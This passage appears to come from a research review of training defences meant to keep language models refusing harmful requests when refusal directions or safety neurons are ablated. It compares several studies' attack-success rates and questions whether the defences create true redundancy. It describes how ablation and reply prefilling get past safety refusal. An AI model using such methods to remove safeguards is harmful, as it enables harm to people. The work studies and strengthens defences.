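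Coalson and Hong tested whether training must also keep the earlier directions removed. In one version of Llama-3-8B, each round removed only the newest direction, so the model could reuse the earlier ones. Removing all ten directions from the finished model raised attack success to 97 per cent, but to only 1 per cent with the cumulative method. The non-cumulative version had also learned five directions that, when added, each made the model refuse more than a fifth of harmless requests. Several directions can therefore each cause refusals without compensating for one another's removal.

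However, the 1 per cent result comes from a test very close to the training condition, because training had erased the same ten directions. In a harder test, which removed one newly found direction from Llama-3-8B, the attack success rate was 0 or 17 per cent, depending on the search method. Two other defences that never erase refusal directions did about as well, averaging 9.0 and 6.8 per cent against 8.5 for the cumulative method. But their models were much less useful, complying with only 26 and 18 per cent of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 92 per cent for the cumulative method.

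### Does a new search find another set that works?

A single fresh search may miss a second set of components that becomes important only after the first is removed, so Xie and colleagues searched their trained Qwen2.5-7B again after each removal.

| Neurons removed in total | Successful attacks out of 313 |
|---|---|
| About 3,700 | 9 |
| 7,401 | 38 |
| 10,191 | 39 |

Removing the second set quadrupled the number of successful attacks. But even after the third removal, only 12 per cent of attacks succeeded, so the searches had not found a set whose removal breaks refusal.

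In a separate test, they kept removing the leading neurons until refusal had weakened by a fixed amount. This took 183 neurons in the original model and 8,004 in the trained one, 44 times as many. That amount of weakening must fall well short of a general failure to refuse, since attack success was only 12 per cent with more than 10,000 neurons removed. The 44-fold increase therefore does not compare the smallest sets of neurons whose removal would break refusal in each model. The 8,004 is also almost exactly the number of neurons masked in training, so the model may have become robust to losses about as large as those it was trained with.

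The model remained useful after the first removal. It answered every harmless request, and its score on science questions fell by only 1.4 points. Xie and colleagues do not report these checks for the later rounds, so incoherent replies could have kept the number of successful attacks low in those rounds.

Ying and colleagues ran five rounds of a different attack, which chooses neurons in its own way. On held-out requests, attack success reached 89 to 96 per cent in published results for four original models, compared with 0 to 12 per cent in the trained versions. Over the five rounds, it rose from 4 to 12 per cent in the trained Llama-3.1-8B but fell to zero by the third round in the trained Qwen2.5-7B.

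One judge found almost no harmful replies from the trained Gemma-2-9B. A second judge, using a different set of requests, gave it an average harmfulness score of 0.26 before any ablation, compared with 0.006 for the original model. The score hardly changed as neurons were removed. Ablation did not cause the high score, but the high score makes the claim that the model stayed safe less certain.

A method could look more robust than it is if training and testing use the same search. Gao and colleagues' five-round test has this weakness because it finds neurons with the same kind of linear classifier as their training. Attack success in that test was 83 per cent without the defence and 9 per cent with it. With a nonlinear classifier, which might find neurons that the linear one misses, attack success was 75 per cent without the defence and 5 per cent with it. They report the same task accuracy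 as in their tests without these attacks, which suggests that they measured it before removing the neurons. The low attack success could therefore partly reflect damage to the model's language.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also varied the search, testing their models with both the method used to choose the training neurons and a second method. They report little attack success even when they removed three times as many neurons as they had from the original models. In response to the concern about overfitting, Xie and colleagues note that they chose neurons afresh in every model and tried two further scoring methods. In Qwen2.5-7B, attacks using these methods succeeded 9 and 4 times after training, down from 238 and 87.

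### A larger set need not contain backups

Refusal can survive larger removals because it is spread across more neurons, even without redundancy. In the earlier example, refusal had a margin of 12. If the model refuses whenever the margin is above zero, the minimal breaking set has three members when three neurons contribute 4 each and twelve when twelve neurons contribute 1 each. No neuron is a backup for another in either case, because each adds the same amount whichever others are missing. Training could also increase the total margin, so that more neurons have to be removed before refusal fails.

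Xie and colleagues use this kind of additive model to explain their method mathematically. They address whether training merely moves refusal to another vulnerable set of neurons by pointing to the repeated searches, which found different neurons each time. They acknowledge that their analysis cannot guarantee that the replacements are fully independent. Researchers could check this by measuring the interaction between two of these sets on the margin for refusing. The interaction should be clearly positive if the sets back each other up.

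Gao and colleagues prove that their method lowers an upper bound on attack success, but the proof does not establish redundancy either. It uses the probability that an attacker exploits at least one safety neuron, but if the neurons were true backups for one another, the attacker would have to disable all of them. The proof also assumes that an attacker cannot exploit the neurons masked in training, although the finished model uses them again.

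Refusal can also be spread over many neurons and still depend on one direction. When Xie and colleagues erased a refusal direction from Qwen2.5-7B, 299 of 313 attacks succeeded against the original model and 289 against the one trained with their method. The method reduced attack success under this ablation, as they say, but by only 3 percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, successful attacks fell from 133 to 17. Training on neurons may therefore create alternative directions in some models and leave refusal dependent on the original one in others.

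In Llama-3-8B, the first five of Coalson and Hong's ten directions were active on harmful requests, but the last five had almost no activity, so the ten are not independent routes to refusal. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds of training produced nonlinear mechanisms that a search for directions cannot capture. The model still refuses when all ten directions are removed, so something outside them must be able to produce refusal. The experiment does not show that each direction could take over from the others.

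The routes to refusal may also share a weakness, which independent routes should not. When a reply already began with words of agreement, this model went on to answer 84 to 88 per cent of harmful requests.

### Redundant or entangled?

Coalson and Hong also removed neurons that mattered for harmful requests but not for ordinary ones. In three of the four original models, attack success reached at least 85 per cent while general accuracy fell by less than 8 per cent. In the trained models, general accuracy had to fall by about 19 per cent before attack success passed 85 per cent. They interpret this difference as greater redundancy in the trained models.

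It could also mean that training moved refusal into neurons the model needs for ordinary language. A search that excludes those neurons would then miss refusal, and ablating the neurons found by a broader search would damage both refusal and general ability. The safeguard would still be harder to remove without ruining the model, but refusal would not have a second route. Attack success here is also measured by searching for refusal phrases, so damaged replies may be counted as successes.

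As Ying and colleagues removed increasing shares of the neurons in a trained Llama-3.2-1B, starting with those most closely linked to safety, the model stopped producing valid text before it stopped refusing. They used a second model to judge whether each reply was valid text.

| Neurons removed | Successful attacks out of 313 | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11 | 100% |
| 5% | 18 | 68% |
| 10% | 16 | 0% |

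At 10 per cent, the judge counted 16 successful attacks even though none of the replies was valid. Ying and colleagues conclude that larger removals destroy the model's language instead of making it comply. When they removed the same numbers of random neurons, only two attacks succeeded at each of these levels, but they report the share of valid replies only for the targeted removals. If random removals left the language mostly intact, the neurons linked to safety would also have to be unusually important for ordinary text, which would point to entanglement. If random removals did just as much damage, the collapse would reflect only the number of neurons removed.
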